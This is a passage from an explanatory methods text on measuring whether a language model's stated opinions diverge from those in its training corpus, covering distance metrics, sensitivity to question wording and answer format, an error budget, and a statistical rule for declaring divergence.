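| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 |

Spreading the answers evenly over the options would have scored 0.582. Post-training increased the 32B model's distance from respondents by 0.20, so the base and post-trained versions must be at least 0.20 apart, and could be much further apart if they err in different directions. When Grief-Albert and colleagues instead asked the models to estimate how the public had answered, the post-trained 32B version did better than its base (0.347 against 0.460). Post-training had evidently not erased the model's information about public opinion, but it had changed how the model answers when asked to answer as a member of the public. Those answers are also not quite the same as the ones an assistant gives in its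 own voice.

The Wasserstein distance assumes that the answers have an order and that neighbouring answers are equally far apart. But in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) judge that only about 40 percent of the answer sets in Santurkar and colleagues' OpinionQA are clearly ordered. The distance is also never negative, so it can't replace the percentages in the stepwise split, where a rise and a fall have to cancel.

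The distance is also never negative, so chance alone produces a positive distance between two samples from the same population. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) therefore reports the distance between samples of people alongside the models' distances. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) puts an interval on each distance by redrawing the survey's respondents 1,000 times and recalculating. The model's answers stay fixed, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about the model. For a corpus, an analyst should redraw both the model's answers and the documents, preferably whole websites at a time, since pages from one site tend to share a view.

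### Essays on one side, tick boxes on the other

Part of any gap between a corpus estimate and a model's measured preferences may come from differences in how the two are measured. The corpus estimate usually comes from documents that argue at length in their writers' own words, while the model's preferences are usually measured with short questions that have fixed answers.

To measure how much wording matters, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models questions on ten political topics, changing only contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On a five-point scale, the answers shifted by an average of 0.74 points in the direction the wording suggested. That is nearly a fifth of the scale's length, which is more than the 11-point gap between corpus and assistant in the example. Changing the terms reversed the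 model's side in 16.9 percent of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2 percent for closed ones. The closed models differed a lot. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 percent of pairs and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 in less than 1 percent, so analysts need to measure this effect for each model they test.

The answer format also matters. When the open-weight models answered in free text instead of choosing an option, they took the same side as in their multiple-choice answers only 70.6 percent of the time. Format can also reverse a ranking. Of the three small models Merzlyakova and colleagues tested, Mistral 7B was closest to human opinion on multiple-choice and open questions but furthest from it on rating scales. *GYROval* (2026) notes that studies disagree about which way fixed options push a model's answers, so there is no standard correction.

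Missing answers can bias the result too. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59 percent of the prompts in which Macmillan-Scott and colleagues described the user, and it failed to answer more often when the description sounded conservative.

The best remedy is to measure the model the same way as the corpus. An analyst can have the assistant write blog posts, columns and forum replies about high streets, in the proportions found in the corpus, and run the same stance classifier over them. If support in those texts is 68 percent rather than 75, then 7 points of the 11-point gap came from the questionnaire. But people mostly ask assistants questions, so the 75 percent figure may still better reflect what users see.

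A shared classifier still needs a hand-labelled sample of each kind of text, because it may be more accurate on one kind than another. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had three language models score the free-text answers. The scorers' ratings correlated at 0.70 to 0.79 for the open-weight models' answers but only at 0.44 to 0.62 for the closed models' answers.

### An error budget

Survey researchers list the ways an estimate can go wrong, from a question's wording to the people who never answer it. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapts that list to the traces people leave online. It separates errors about what a post shows about its writer (measurement) from errors about whom the writers represent (representation). The framework was designed mainly for social media, but it needs little change for a corpus. The error sizes below are invented for the corpus estimate of 64 percent.

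| Error | Closest match in TED-On | Example size | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling: chance differences between the sample and the corpus | Sampling error, carried over from surveys | ±2 points | More documents |
| Labelling: the classifier misreads a stance | Trace augmentation error | ±3 points | More hand-labelled documents |
| Voice: the text states a view its writer doesn't hold | A weak link between the trace and what it should measure | Up to 3 points either way | Separate labels for endorsed and reported views |
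| Selection: the writers differ from the population | Platform coverage and user selection errors | 18 points too high | Survey anchors |
| Undisclosed share: outsiders can't see some of the text | Restricted access to data | None for an open corpus | Disclosure by the developer |

Only the sampling error shrinks as the analyst processes more of the corpus. It is about 2 points with 2,400 documents that take a side and about 1 point with 9,600.

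Voice is a separate source of error from labelling, because a perfectly labelled text can still mislead. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,129 people's survey answers with the stances annotators read in their tweets. The annotators identified most of the people who held a stance, but on some topics, a fair number of the people they identified had not reported that stance in the survey. Some people had tweeted at a different time from the survey, and some tweets addressed a slightly different question. Annotators and respondents also made mistakes, so the survey isn't a perfect standard either.

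The 18 points of selection error (the first two changes in the stepwise split) matter if the analyst uses the corpus to estimate what the population thinks, but not if the corpus itself is the reference point.

An analyst can combine the independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the assistant's figure has an error of 4 points, mostly from wording. Combined with the sampling and labelling errors, that gives √(2² + 3² + 4²) = 5.4 points. The voice error may push every document in the same direction and won't average out, so it is safer to add all 3 points of it, for a total of 8.4.

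### When to call a gap divergence

A gap between the model and the corpus estimate should be called divergence only if it exceeds their combined uncertainty and persists when the target quantity changes, for example from the share of documents to the share of words or training exposure.

In the example, the 11-point gap between assistant and corpus passes the first test because it is more than 8.4 points. It would fail if outsiders couldn't see a tenth of the text. Support in the whole corpus could then be anywhere from 57.6 to 67.6 percent, and the assistant's 75 percent is only 7.4 points above the top of that range, which is less than 8.4. The same answers that show divergence from an open corpus therefore wouldn't be enough to show it from a commercial corpus, even a largely visible one.

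The second test guards against mistaking the effect of repetition for divergence. Suppose the developer trained several times on a set of well-written essays in favour of closure, so that support is 64 percent by document but 73 percent by exposure. The assistant is then only 2 points from the exposure figure, and repetition explains most of the apparent divergence. If support is instead 60 percent by exposure, the gap grows to 15 points and the finding of divergence still holds. An analyst who knows the exact exposure and only wants to know what the model could have inherited could reasonably skip this test.

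The rule is strict and will miss some real divergence, so a gap that fails it does not show that the model matches its corpus. With an uncertainty of 8.4 points, a measured gap of 3 points is compatible with a true gap of more than 11. To claim a match, an analyst should choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and show that the measured gap plus the uncertainty is below it.

The threshold also has to rise with the number of questions. An analyst who tests a hundred positions, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, should expect about five apparent divergences even if the model hasn't diverged on any of them.
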